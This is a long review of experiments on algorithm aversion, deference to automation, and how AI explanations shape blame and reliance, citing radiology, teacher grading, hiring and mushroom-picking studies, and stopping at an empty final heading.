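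This would also explain how people react when the expert agrees with the AI. Ozer's respondents seem to have thought that a judge who went along with an algorithm was handing over a decision that belonged to the judge. People don't expect a radiologist to have personal views about whether a patient is bleeding, so agreeing with the AI looks like confirming a finding rather than giving up a decision.

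What observers know about the AI's accuracy may also matter, although the studies gave people similar information about it. Neither Madanay nor Ozer gave any error rates. Ozer's respondents read only that computer scientists and criminal justice experts had designed the algorithm. Bernstein's jurors penalised the override in the brain bleed case only when they had no error rate. So if accuracy explains the difference between jurors and voters, it must be because of what people assume about accuracy when they aren't told. Many may suppose that a computer reads images almost perfectly but that no one can predict crime well, and so see overriding a scan-reading AI as reckless and overriding a crime predictor as reasonable. The finding about trust in experts fits this explanation, because the respondents who blamed the overriding judge most were those who generally trusted expert advice most.

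Unlike the radiology experiments, Ozer's study included a human adviser. Overriding a probation officer had about the same effect as overriding an algorithm. If the same is true in radiology, replacing the AI with a second radiologist would leave the first one about as exposed to blame.

Experiments could separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time. If people's reactions depend on how accurate they assume the judge's algorithm is, telling them it is right 95% of the time should make them much harsher on a judge who overrides it. If they think the decision belongs to the judge, the figure should make little difference. A radiology story could test the same thing with a judgement call, such as whether a frail patient should have a risky biopsy. If people think that decision belongs to the doctor, jurors should forgive an override more easily, even if the AI is very accurate.

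## Algorithm aversion and deference to automation in advice experiments

Experiments in which participants make the decision themselves, with advice from a person or an algorithm, have produced seemingly contradictory results. In some, participants are suspicious of algorithms (algorithm aversion). In others, they check algorithms too little (automation deference) or give advice more weight because they think it came from an algorithm (algorithm appreciation). Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what participants knew about the algorithm and what the researchers compared it with.

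### Measuring the weight of advice

Many of these experiments use the judge-advisor design. A participant (the "judge") answers a question, receives advice and then gives a final answer. Researchers divide how far the participant moved by how far away the advice was:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the truth. They scored how far each person moved towards the advice, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it completely. Someone who first guessed 183 pounds and then settled on 177 moved 6 of the 20 pounds, a score of (177 − 183) ÷ (163 − 183) = 0.30. Settling on 174 would give 0.45.

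The ideal weight to give advice depends on how good the advice is. If the participant and the adviser are equally accurate and make unrelated errors, the best final answer is halfway between their estimates (a weight of 0.5), because their errors partly cancel out. If the advice is the average of n such people, the ideal weight is n/(n + 1), which is 0.91 for ten people and 0.997 for 314.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 346 results from earlier experiments with 17,296 people. On average, participants moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

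Weight on advice can be misleading when the first answer is close to the advice. Someone who changes an estimate from 164 pounds to 160 after seeing advice of 163 scores 4, and researchers usually reduce such scores to 1. An average can also hide how individuals responded, since 0.45 could mean that everyone moved a little under halfway toward the advice or that 45% of people adopted it and the rest ignored it. A high weight is desirable only when the advice is good.

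### Losing confidence after seeing mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) used a simpler, all-or-nothing choice. In its first study, 361 people played a business school admissions officer and forecast past students' performance as a percentile among their classmates. A statistical model made forecasts for the same students from the same information. Participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students.

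Before choosing whether to bet on the model, some participants saw 15 of its forecasts next to the students' real results, some saw how 15 of their own had turned out, some saw both, and the rest saw neither. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to bet on it, even if they had seen it outperform them. The model's forecasts were off by 22 percentile points on average and the participants' by 27, and betting on the model would have earned participants an average of $1.78 instead of $1.38.

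Dietvorst and colleagues got the same result when 1,036 people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task in which the participants' errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. The result also held when participants chose between the model's forecasts and another person's, so pride in one's own judgement can't fully explain it.

Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's forecasts. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.70 without practice and 2.47 after seeing how they had done, a difference that could be due to chance.

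Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. One reason may be that participants had more to learn about the model. People already know that humans misjudge students, but a model that its makers call sophisticated may sound nearly infallible until it misses by 22 points. If so, lowering their confidence was reasonable, and their mistake was in how they then bet. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform.

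This might partly explain why, in the brain bleed case, Bernstein's jurors were less harsh on a radiologist who overrode the AI when they knew its error rate. A radiologist who dismisses false alarms every week has seen far more of a system's mistakes than any juror, and may consider overriding it much less reckless than a juror would.

English, Denison and Friedman (2021), in *The computer judge*, point out an apparent conflict between Dietvorst's experiments and Awad's driving experiments, in which people blamed a machine less than a human when both had erred. But Dietvorst's participants were choosing whom to rely on next rather than judging who was at fault, and people can stop relying on a machine without blaming it.

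The same researchers later found a partial remedy. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Doctors who can override an AI have at least that much control, so they may be more willing to use it.

### Preferring advice from an algorithm

Logg and colleagues gave people advice without telling them how the adviser had performed. In most of their experiments, everyone received identical advice and only the label naming its source differed. The researchers could do this honestly because they had averaged many people's guesses, and an average is both the opinion of a group and the output of a simple algorithm.

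| What participants estimated | Number of people | Human adviser | Weight on human advice | Weight on algorithm's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 202 | Participants in an earlier study | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Songs' positions in the music charts | 215 | 275 other participants | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How much one person would like another on a date | 286 | 48 people in another study | 0.26 | 0.38 |
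| The same man's weight | 154 | One other participant | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The 154 people in the last row include a third group, who saw both advisers and chose one. Three quarters of them picked the algorithm. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the dating result. On average, the researchers expected people to give the human advice 14 points more weight than the algorithm's, but people gave it 12 points less.

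People may prefer an algorithm to a stranger and still use it far too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues told one group that their advice came from a single person and another group that it came from an algorithm based on 314 people's estimates. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24, when the ideal was about 0.5, and the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34, when the ideal was about 1. They therefore gave the algorithm more weight than the person but fell further short of the ideal with the algorithm. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes a more recent study that points to a similar conclusion, that people get less out of good advice than they could.

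The preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was people's own judgment. Logg and colleagues had 403 people choose whose estimate would determine their bonus, using Dietvorst's airline task. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, but only 66% did when it was their own. Participants were about equally confident in the algorithm either way, and more confident in themselves than in a stranger. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore probably attachment to one's own opinion.

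Logg and colleagues also put four questions to 301 ordinary participants and 70 people who worked in American national security, many of whom made forecasts for a living. The ordinary participants gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. Ordinary participants who received the algorithm's advice made better forecasts than professionals who received it, and Logg and colleagues conclude that giving the advice little weight made the professionals less accurate.

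The data on accuracy come from only three forecasts, and the advice was poor on one of them. The researchers used the Brier score, which measures squared error from 0 (perfect) to 2. The advice scored 0.08 on Tesla's car sales and 0.42 on the timetable for Brexit, but 1.55 on whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack, because it gave a 12% chance to something that happened. Its average of 0.68 was worse than the 0.50 someone would have scored by answering "50%" every time. The advice would probably do better over many questions, but three forecasts can't show that professionals are generally less accurate when they ignore it.

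Logg's results are compatible with Dietvorst's. Dietvorst's participants who had not seen the model perform either preferred it to human forecasts or were indifferent, and Logg's participants never saw their algorithm perform. Logg and colleagues complain, fairly, that later papers cite Dietvorst as evidence that people generally dislike algorithms, when the finding was about how people react after seeing an algorithm err.

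### How the adviser sounds

Some experiments find aversion without showing participants any results, so having seen the algorithm fail can't fully explain people's preferences. Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert?*, looked at how earlier researchers had introduced the two advisers. The human was usually a physician, a financial expert or "a very well qualified person" in studies where people preferred the human, and another participant in studies where they preferred the algorithm.

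Hou and Jung ran two experiments that differed only in how they described the human and the algorithm. One produced algorithm appreciation and the other produced algorithm aversion. In both, and in a third experiment that compared more descriptions, the descriptions had their effect by changing how competent each adviser seemed. So a result in either direction may show little about people's attitude to algorithms if the researchers gave one adviser stronger credentials, such as a medical degree for the human and none for the algorithm.

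People may have treated "an algorithm" as they would treat any adviser who sounded good, and the weights they gave to advice fit this account. In the meta-analysis of advice experiments, advisers who sounded good got 16 points more weight than those who sounded poor. In Logg's experiments, algorithms got 10 to 16 points more weight than human advisers.

Competence can't be the only factor in whether people prefer a human's advice or an algorithm's. Hou and Jung's list includes a 2009 experiment by Önkal and colleagues in which people preferred a financial expert to a statistical model, even though both were described as good at predicting share prices. Logg's ordinary participants preferred the algorithm even when most of the human advice came from tournament forecasters, who presumably sounded more skilled than random participants.

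### Whether people use advice, and how much

People's beliefs about the task also matter. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) recruited over 1,100 people for experiments in which the advice was again identical under both labels. Participants answered by moving a slider between two options, saw advice they had been told was 80% accurate, and could then move the slider again. In the main experiments, they each answered 32 questions on one of four tasks.

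| Task | Who most participants thought would do better | Label that made more answers change |
|---|---|---|
| Dating a painting | AI (67%) | AI |
| Recognising a city from a photograph | AI (62%) | AI |
| Guessing someone's income from census data | AI (66%) | AI |
| Spotting sarcasm in online posts | The average person (80%) | Human |

The label affected how often people changed their answers, but those who did changed them by similar amounts whichever label they had seen. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore propose a two-stage "activation-integration" model, in which a person first decides whether to use the advice and then how far to adjust their answer.

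An average weight on advice combines how many people use the advice with how far they move towards it. Suppose that everyone who uses advice moves three quarters of the way towards it. If 60% of people use the algorithm's advice and 40% use a stranger's, the average weights are 0.45 and 0.30, as in Logg's first experiment. The algorithm's average is higher in this example only because more people use its advice. If doctors behaved this way, someone designing a diagnostic tool would want to know why some of them disregard it entirely, which an average weight doesn't reveal.

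Only the sarcasm task favoured humans, so the claim that people's beliefs about a task drive the difference depends heavily on that one case. Vodrahalli and colleagues found similar results in other countries and among dermatologists deciding whether to biopsy a lesion.

### What the pooled studies found

In a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, people preferred AI when they saw it as more capable than humans and didn't think the decision needed to be personalised. This preference was small (d = 0.27). When either condition failed, people preferred humans, and that preference was medium-sized (d = 0.50).

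Medicine may produce so much aversion because patients think their own cases are unusual. A patient may accept that an AI reads scans better than a doctor and still want a person to decide on treatment. Yeun Joon Kim suggested something similar about the patients who blamed hospitals for AI errors. Logg's dating experiment is harder to explain, because participants leaned towards the algorithm even though few questions seem more personal than whether two people will get on. They may have thought that 48 strangers knew no more about the couple than the algorithm did.

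The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises another meta-analysis, on advice from generative AI. The meta-analysis separates decision-makers, who have to accept or reject a recommendation, from bystanders, who only evaluate it. Decision-makers generally preferred human advice, while bystanders showed no significant preference. The decision-makers' preference was weaker when the matter felt distant, for example because it had little personal relevance. That fits Logg's results, because a stranger's weight has little personal relevance to participants.

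The distinction resembles the one between decision-makers and observers, although a bystander in this meta-analysis rates advice, while a juror judges somebody who received it. Still, the result gives reason to expect that people who would hesitate to follow an AI themselves could think its advice as good as a doctor's when they judge the doctor. In the larger meta-analysis, appreciation of AI was similarly stronger when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour.

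Both meta-analyses combine very different technologies and tasks, so they are a poor guide to any single case. *From Tools to Agents*, by Li, Lai and Wang, pools another 287 results from over 119,000 people and also lists capability among the features that affect whether people accept AI. Capability comes up in nearly all of this research, and AI systems have become much more capable, so older experiments may understate how readily people would follow an AI today.

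### Hesitating over an X-ray

Recording only whether people accept advice misses how long they hesitate first. van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, also timed the decision. In each of two experiments, 46 people recruited online looked at X-rays of limbs. Above each image was a verdict, "Fractured" or "Not fractured", supposedly from an AI or from humans, who were described as other participants in the first experiment and trained radiologists in the second. Participants pressed one key to agree and another to disagree. The verdicts were right about 65% of the time in the first experiment and 60% in the second.

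People took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to the AI than to other participants, and 47 milliseconds longer than to radiologists. To find out why, van Maanen and colleagues fitted a model in which evidence for "agree" and for "disagree" builds up until one reaches a threshold. People could be slower because the evidence builds up more slowly, as it would if they found the AI's verdicts less convincing, or because they are more careful and set a higher threshold.

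The estimates favoured the higher threshold. In the first experiment, when people agreed with a correct verdict, they needed 3.90 units of evidence if it came from the AI and 3.51 if it came from other participants. Evidence built up at 4.01 units a second in both cases, so the extra 0.39 units would take about 97 milliseconds (0.39 ÷ 4.01 seconds), close to the delay the researchers measured.

The evidence is weaker in the second experiment. For three of the four kinds of response, the model's estimated probability that the threshold was higher for the AI was between 70% and 83%. For the fourth, it was 31%, which slightly favors a lower threshold for the AI. The time difference was also smaller when the human advisers were radiologists than when they were other participants, although the researchers had expected expert humans to make people more wary of the AI.

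This hesitation had little effect on what people decided. In the first experiment, they agreed with the AI about as often as with other participants. In the second, the only clear difference was for correct verdicts of "Not fractured", where they agreed with the radiologists 92% of the time and with the AI 88%. People's tendency to agree with whatever verdict they saw was 5 to 30 times larger than the effect of whether it came from the AI or a human. They accepted about a quarter of the wrong verdicts, so in this experiment uncritical acceptance of advice was a bigger problem than suspicion of machines.

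Trained radiologists seem to make different mistakes. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions and found that their performance did not improve on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, which makes them too slow to change their minds. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as statistically independent, although the two overlap, which makes them too confident when the AI agrees. Two doctors who examine the same blurry image can easily make the same mistake, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between two separate tests.

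### Teachers who let an AI's harsh marks stand

Research on deference to machines goes back at least to the 1990s. In an experiment by Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998), people considering logic problems agreed more with an argument when they thought it came from an "expert system" than from a human. Dijkstra (1999) found that people kept this preference even after seeing the system make mistakes, the opposite of what Dietvorst found. The tasks may explain the difference, since Dietvorst's participants saw the correct answer beside each forecast, while someone reading a plausible argument has to find the flaw unaided.

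Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether experts defer even when the mistake is easy to see. They asked 1,339 Greek teachers to mark a piece of student work in their own subject. Each teacher saw which of the student's five answers were correct, along with a mark of 5 out of 10 that supposedly came from a colleague or an AI. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was harsh, while others saw work with only one, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was lenient.

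The outcome was the distance between the teacher's own mark and the fair one, where 0 meant the teacher had fully corrected the mistake and 3 meant they had left it unchanged.

| Mistake in the suggested mark | Distance from fair mark, "colleague" | Distance from fair mark, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

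Teachers corrected harsh marks less when they thought an AI had given them. Goulas and colleagues describe the gap as 22% larger under the AI label, which is the adjusted difference of 0.30 divided by 1.38. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20, or 14%. The adjustment is legitimate because it accounts for the teachers' subjects, counties and backgrounds, but either way the AI label lowered the student's mark by only a few tenths of a point out of ten.

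The teachers' general deference to the suggested mark was much larger. They did not give a first answer, so their exact weight on advice is unknown. If we assume that they would all have given the fair mark unaided, and that they strayed from it only towards the 5, their weight on the harsh mark was about 0.46 for a colleague and 0.53 for the AI. Their weight on the lenient mark was about 0.64 for a colleague and 0.60 for the AI. These estimates are rough and probably too high, since some teachers may have had their own reasons to depart from the fair mark. But they are all above the 0.37 typical for a neutrally described adviser, even though the teachers had a list in front of them showing that the advice was wrong.

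Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, writes that teachers corrected the lenient marks equally well whatever the source. However, the remaining error was larger than for harsh marks, perhaps because teachers don't like giving a student 2 out of 10. The uncertainty range for the lenient marks also includes an effect of the AI label as large as the one for harsh marks. Although a combined analysis found a statistically significant difference between the two situations, it is too early to conclude that the label has no effect on lenient marks.

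Goulas and colleagues think that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence, but two of their findings can't both be true of the same teachers. They report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both situations, though by less when the mark was harsh. In their mediation analysis, however, they attribute about 73% of the AI label's effect on harsh marks to teachers seeing more ability in the AI than in the colleague. Teachers also gave the ratings after they had marked the work, so someone who had left a harsh mark unchanged had a reason to call the marker competent.

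Teachers may also think of strictness as a human habit. A teacher who sees a colleague's low mark may decide that the colleague is a hard marker and raise the mark, but may have no such explanation for a machine's low mark. That would require teachers to think of machines as impartial, and an experiment by English and colleagues suggests that people don't. Participants read the evidence against a bus company accused of causing an accident that killed a dog, then rated how likely a judge was to find against the company on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.30 for a computer judge and 4.61 for a human one. Teachers who expected the same of an AI marker should have discounted its harsh marks, but they did the opposite.

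The effect of the AI label on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or were confident with technology. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* quotes Megalokonomou calling this "counterintuitive and concerning". This pattern is less certain than the main result, because the ranges for some groups overlap and Goulas and colleagues advise caution in comparing them. If it holds up, a school that appoints its keenest AI users to check the AI's marking might be choosing the wrong people.

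### Stated trust and actual reliance

These experiments suggest that people are more likely to reject an algorithm's advice if they have seen it make mistakes, if the alternative is their own judgement or a human expert's, and if the decision seems to need knowledge of a particular person. They seem more likely to prefer its advice if they know nothing of its record, if the alternative is a stranger's, and if the question is factual and of little consequence to them. A radiologist who overrides an AI's flag has usually seen the AI make mistakes and is choosing their own judgement over its advice, and both conditions favour rejection. A juror with no information about the AI's errors meets one of the conditions for preferring its advice.

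Deference can occur in either case, because it concerns what people do with wrong advice. Someone who gives all advice a weight of 0.4 underuses an excellent algorithm and also takes on 40% of the error whenever the algorithm is badly wrong. If people are poor at telling good advice from bad and compromise with all of it, that would explain both aversion in one experiment and deference in another.

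Asking people how much they trust an AI doesn't reliably show whether they will rely on it too much or too little. On a scale from −5 to 5, the Greek teachers averaged −1.03 for willingness to let AI mark work and −1.33 for whether this was ethically acceptable. They still went along with the AI's harsh marks more than with a colleague's. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant", Megalokonomou told Dolan. In the larger meta-analysis, by contrast, people's stated attitudes were more favourable to AI than their behaviour. So a hospital couldn't survey its staff and adjust the answers up or down by a fixed amount.

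People can also rely on a source for reasons unrelated to whether they believe it. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who compared explanations of electrical engineering from humans and from AI. The students trusted teaching assistants more, but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They used AI more despite expecting it to make mistakes, and one explained, "I can check it privately without anyone judging me". Eight interviews can't establish how common this is.

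Fear of lawsuits could also lead doctors to follow AI advice they don't trust. In a survey of trust, a radiologist who acted on a doubtful AI flag for the legal reasons Grayson Baird describes would look like one about to override it.

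## How explanations change blame and reliance

An AI that flags a brain scan can also explain the flag, for example by colouring the part of the image that most influenced its verdict or adding a sentence of text. Such an explanation concerns one verdict, whereas the error rates that made Bernstein's jurors more lenient describe a system's performance over many. Explanations are often post hoc, meaning that software generates them after the verdict, and they don't always accurately describe how the system reached it.

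When an expert and an AI disagree, an explanation could affect whether the expert overrides the AI and whom others blame if the decision turns out badly. Researchers have mostly studied these effects separately.

### Two opposed predictions about blame

One argument for explanations is that they could close what the philosopher Andreas Matthias called the responsibility gap. If a system keeps learning from new data, its developers can't fully predict what it will do and its users may not understand it, so it may not be fair to hold anyone responsible. An explanation could let people trace a decision back to a human choice. If a hospital learns that its AI sent a patient home because she was a woman, it can ask who built the system that way and who approved it.

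Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, predict nearly the reverse. They rely partly on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who sees blame as a response to the reasons someone acted on, so a system that gives reasons gives people something to blame it for. Reasons may also make a decision look intentional, and explanations can make a system seem more capable than it is. Under the path model of blame, both effects would increase blame on the AI, which would then obscure the role of the people who built it.

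Lima and colleagues also worry about the people the AI makes decisions about. A "counterfactual" explanation tells a rejected loan applicant what would have changed the result, such as more collateral. Its supporters think this gives the applicant some control. Lima and colleagues reply that an applicant who has no more collateral can do nothing with the information, but other people may see the rejection as partly the applicant's fault. Developers decide what an explanation includes, so they could design it to draw attention to the applicant or the algorithm instead of themselves. Lima and colleagues mention doctors and other users only briefly, as people who may absorb the developers' share of the blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

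The 2022 paper presents an argument, and most of the experiments it cites involved AI systems that gave no explanations. It predicts that people will blame an AI more if it explains itself, a prediction that experiments can test.

### Reasons for rejecting a job applicant

Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds tested a similar question with robots in 2006. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) summarises their result: people blamed a machine's users less when the machine explained why it had made a mistake. This is evidence against the hope that explanations will keep humans responsible.

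Lima and colleagues then ran three larger experiments. In the first, 209 Americans read about Taylor, a new graduate who applies to a software firm and is rejected by its AI. Some participants read a rejection email that gave no reason, others read that Taylor lacked experience, and the rest read that the AI had rejected Taylor for being a woman. Participants rated how much blame the AI, its developer and the firm each deserved, on separate scales from 0 to 6.

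The second and third experiments were set in a hospital emergency room, where an AI decided that a patient wasn't critical and could wait. Some versions gave no explanation. In others, the explanation was that the patient had no pre-existing conditions, was a woman or, in some versions of the third experiment, was African American. After eight hours, the patient either saw a doctor and got a prescription or died.

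| Experiment | Who was blamed | No explanation | Ordinary explanation | Discriminatory explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring (209 people) | AI | 3.25 | 2.68 | 3.18 |
| | Developer | 3.51 | 3.78 | 5.25 |
| | Firm using it | 3.91 | 3.90 | 5.07 |
| Emergency room (406) | AI | 3.62 | 3.04 | 3.71 |
| | Developer | 4.27 | 3.96 | 4.96 |
| | Hospital | 4.74 | 4.54 | 5.06 |
| Emergency room (538) | AI | 3.05 | 3.19 | 3.17 |
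| | Developer | 3.88 | 4.02 | 4.88 |
| | Hospital | 4.65 | 4.69 | 4.93 |

An ordinary explanation did not reliably change how much people blamed any party in any of the three experiments. A discriminatory explanation raised blame of the developer considerably and blame of the user somewhat less. Lima and colleagues report these effects as partial eta squared, which measures how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between versions. In the hiring experiment, it was 0.17 for the developer, 0.08 for the firm and 0.01 for the AI, though the effect for the AI could easily be due to chance.

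Neither prediction did well. Ordinary explanations didn't shift blame towards humans or towards the AI. If anything, the AI got slightly less blame when it gave an ordinary reason, the opposite of the 2022 prediction. Pooling the averages from the three experiments gives a drop of about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is small enough to be chance.

The discriminatory versions are a harder test of that prediction. If people blame a machine for its reasons, they should blame it more for a bad one, such as rejecting Taylor for being a woman. Participants thought the decision was unfair and blamed the developer for it, but they blamed the AI no more than when it gave no explanation. Lima and colleagues suggest that people don't think a machine has the kind of mind that could be prejudiced.

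Participants who learned of the discrimination always learned of it from the AI's own explanation, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of knowing about the discrimination. The developer might have received just as much blame if an auditor or a journalist had exposed it. The experiments do show that an explanation can reveal discrimination to people.

People's views about machines predicted blame of the AI much better than anything in the stories did. Lima and colleagues sorted participants' comments by whether they treated the AI as something that can deserve blame, rejected the idea, or pointed to its programming or the humans using it. Their statistical model accounted for 44% of the variation in blame of the AI with these categories and 3% without them. Much of this is circular, because participants wrote the comments to justify ratings they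 had just given. But people who thought the AI was to blame also blamed its developer a little more, which doesn't fit the fear that AI will serve as a scapegoat.

### Poisonous mushrooms

In the first experiment of *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024), 410 people decided which of 15 photographed mushrooms to pick for a meal, with help from an app that classified each one as edible or not. For about half of the participants, the app also highlighted the parts of the photograph that had mattered most to its classification and showed similar pictures from its training data. All participants then imagined that they had followed the app's advice and given a friend a mushroom that turned out to be poisonous.

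Participants who had seen explanations blamed the AI less than those who hadn't (an average of 3.72 against 4.15 on a scale from 1 to 7, d = 0.25). The two groups blamed themselves about equally (5.53 with explanations and 5.34 without, a difference that could be chance). Leichtmann and colleagues had expected this sort of pattern. An explanation may show that the app is relying on the wrong thing, such as the grass behind the mushroom, and a user who could have noticed that has less excuse for blaming the app.

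The second experiment, with 501 people, tested three kinds of explanation separately: highlighting, similar pictures, and highlighting with labels for the features the app had detected. None of them reliably changed how much people blamed the AI or themselves. As before, people who saw explanations blamed the AI slightly less and themselves slightly more, but all three groups were compared with the same control group, so the matching results are weaker evidence than three independent comparisons would be. With about 125 people per group, each comparison had at best a 50% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the first experiment.

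Leichtmann and colleagues also asked the second group whether they could have recognised the wrong classification. Those who thought they could have blamed themselves more, although the correlation was weak (0.17). Blaming the AI was not correlated with blaming oneself (0.01), though it should have been if people were using the AI as a scapegoat to protect themselves. It was strongly correlated with blaming the developers (0.63).

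The explanations may have had little effect because participants never saw one for the mushroom that poisoned their friend. They saw explanations for the photographs, then had to imagine the fatal recommendation and whether anything about it would have looked wrong. In a real case, people could check the recorded explanation for warning signs.

### What an explanation has to reveal

These results suggest that people react to the content of an explanation rather than to its presence. An ordinary explanation, such as a lack of experience or of pre-existing conditions, gives observers no information about who is at fault. A discriminatory one shows that somebody built or approved a system that treats women differently, which breaks a norm. An explanation that looks wrong shows that the person relying on the AI had a chance to catch the mistake. In the path model, the discriminatory explanation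 helps identify the violation and who was obliged to prevent it, while the one that looks wrong changes how much capacity the user had to prevent the mistake.

The evidence that explanations increase the developer's blame is much better than the evidence that they increase the user's. In three experiments with over 1,100 people, the developer's blame rose by 0.7 to 1.7 points on a seven-point scale. The idea that users are more blameworthy when they get an explanation, because they could have noticed the error, rests on a weak correlation and one small effect that didn't replicate.

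Kim and Hinds's result makes sense if the robot's explanation showed that the robot was at fault, since the people around it would have been less to blame. The explanations in Lima and colleagues' study justified the decision and included no admission of a mistake, which may be why they didn't reduce anyone's blame.

### Changing one's mind

People can only notice an error in an explanation if they read it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found that people often don't read them. Participants predicted whether each of 15 university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out, then saw the AI's prediction and gave a final answer. The researchers set up the AI to be right about 11 of the 15. Some participants saw only the prediction, and others also saw which facts about the student had most influenced it, shown as highlighting,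 a bar chart or a paragraph of text. The analysis covers 283 people.

The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of participants who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. On that question, the AI agreed with what participants already thought. Participants generally spent about half as long on their second answer when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. People apparently pay attention to explanations mainly when the AI disagrees with them.

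When their answer conflicted with the AI's, participants switched to the AI's answer 43% of the time. They switched in 48% of the cases where the AI was right, so they under-relied on it in about half of those cases. They also over-relied on it, switching in 34% of the cases where it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, compared with the 73% they would have scored by copying the AI's answer every time.

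If explanations help people to tell good advice from bad, they should widen the gap between the two switching rates.

| Participants | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI experience, all versions | 51.0% | 40.2% | 10.8 |
| No AI experience, text explanation | 76.7% | 73.3% | 3.4 |
| AI experience, all versions | 47.1% | 32.3% | 14.8 |
| AI experience, text explanation | 51.1% | 36.9% | 14.2 |
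| AI experience, bar chart | 53.0% | 59.0% | −6.0 |

Text explanations persuaded inexperienced people to switch about three quarters of the time, whether or not the AI was right. People with AI experience were more sceptical of the text, but the bar charts misled them more often than helped them. Highlighting was the quickest to take in but had no reliable effect on switching. All three formats contained the same information, so the format seems to have mattered more than the content.

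Spillner and colleagues write that text made people 6.5 times as likely to switch, but 6.5 is an odds ratio. At the baseline of their statistical model, it corresponds to a rise in the probability of switching from about 36% to 79%, a little more than double. The estimate is also very uncertain, with the odds ratio ranging from 2 to 22. The researchers designed the study to answer other questions and analysed it this way only after seeing how little time people spent on the explanations, so somebody should test the pattern on new participants before designing a system around it.

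### Rationales that discourage overrides

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) studied the same problem using real decisions. In the study, 228 people screened 48 proposals submitted to a competition run by MIT Solve, which supports projects with a social purpose. One group worked without AI, another saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and a third saw the same recommendation with a written rationale. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of the evaluators were experts and 156 were not, although some news accounts describe all of them as experienced.

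The evaluators made 3,002 decisions. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a company blog post about the study, reports that evaluators agreed with the AI about 75% of the time in both groups that saw its recommendations, against a baseline of 54% in the group that didn't. If the recommendations never led anyone to disagree with the AI, they changed the decision in 21 of every 46 cases where people would otherwise have disagreed with it. That is about 46%, close to the 43% switching rate among Spillner's participants.

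Overall agreement was about the same with and without rationales, so the rationales mostly changed which recommendations people followed. They made evaluators more willing to accept rejections, including some wrong ones. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the researchers' conclusion that rationales suppress "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects the AI's advice, because persuasive text replaces checking. The Greek teachers who let an AI's harsh marks stand made a similar mistake. Rejecting may feel safer, particularly when the reasons are already written out.

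The two published accounts of the results differ on whether recommendations with rationales improved decisions. In the 2025 conference paper, both AI groups made better decisions than the group without AI. In the 2026 version that Wright reports, bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales didn't. Since both accounts describe the same experiment, the benefit in the rationale group is probably small enough to depend on how the researchers analyse the data. In both accounts, recommendations with rationales led to no better decisions than bare recommendations did.

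In this study, a rejection counts as wrong if a panel of four human experts disagreed with it. Nobody knows which rejected proposals would have succeeded, and the panel could share the AI's blind spots or have its own. This weakens any claim about the quality of the AI's advice more than the comparison between the two AI groups, which were judged against the same panel.

*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) concludes that organisations should withhold rationales when screening ideas. It also suggests having the AI write the strongest case for each idea before people score it, which would counteract their tendency to dwell on the risks.

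### Evidence instead of explanations

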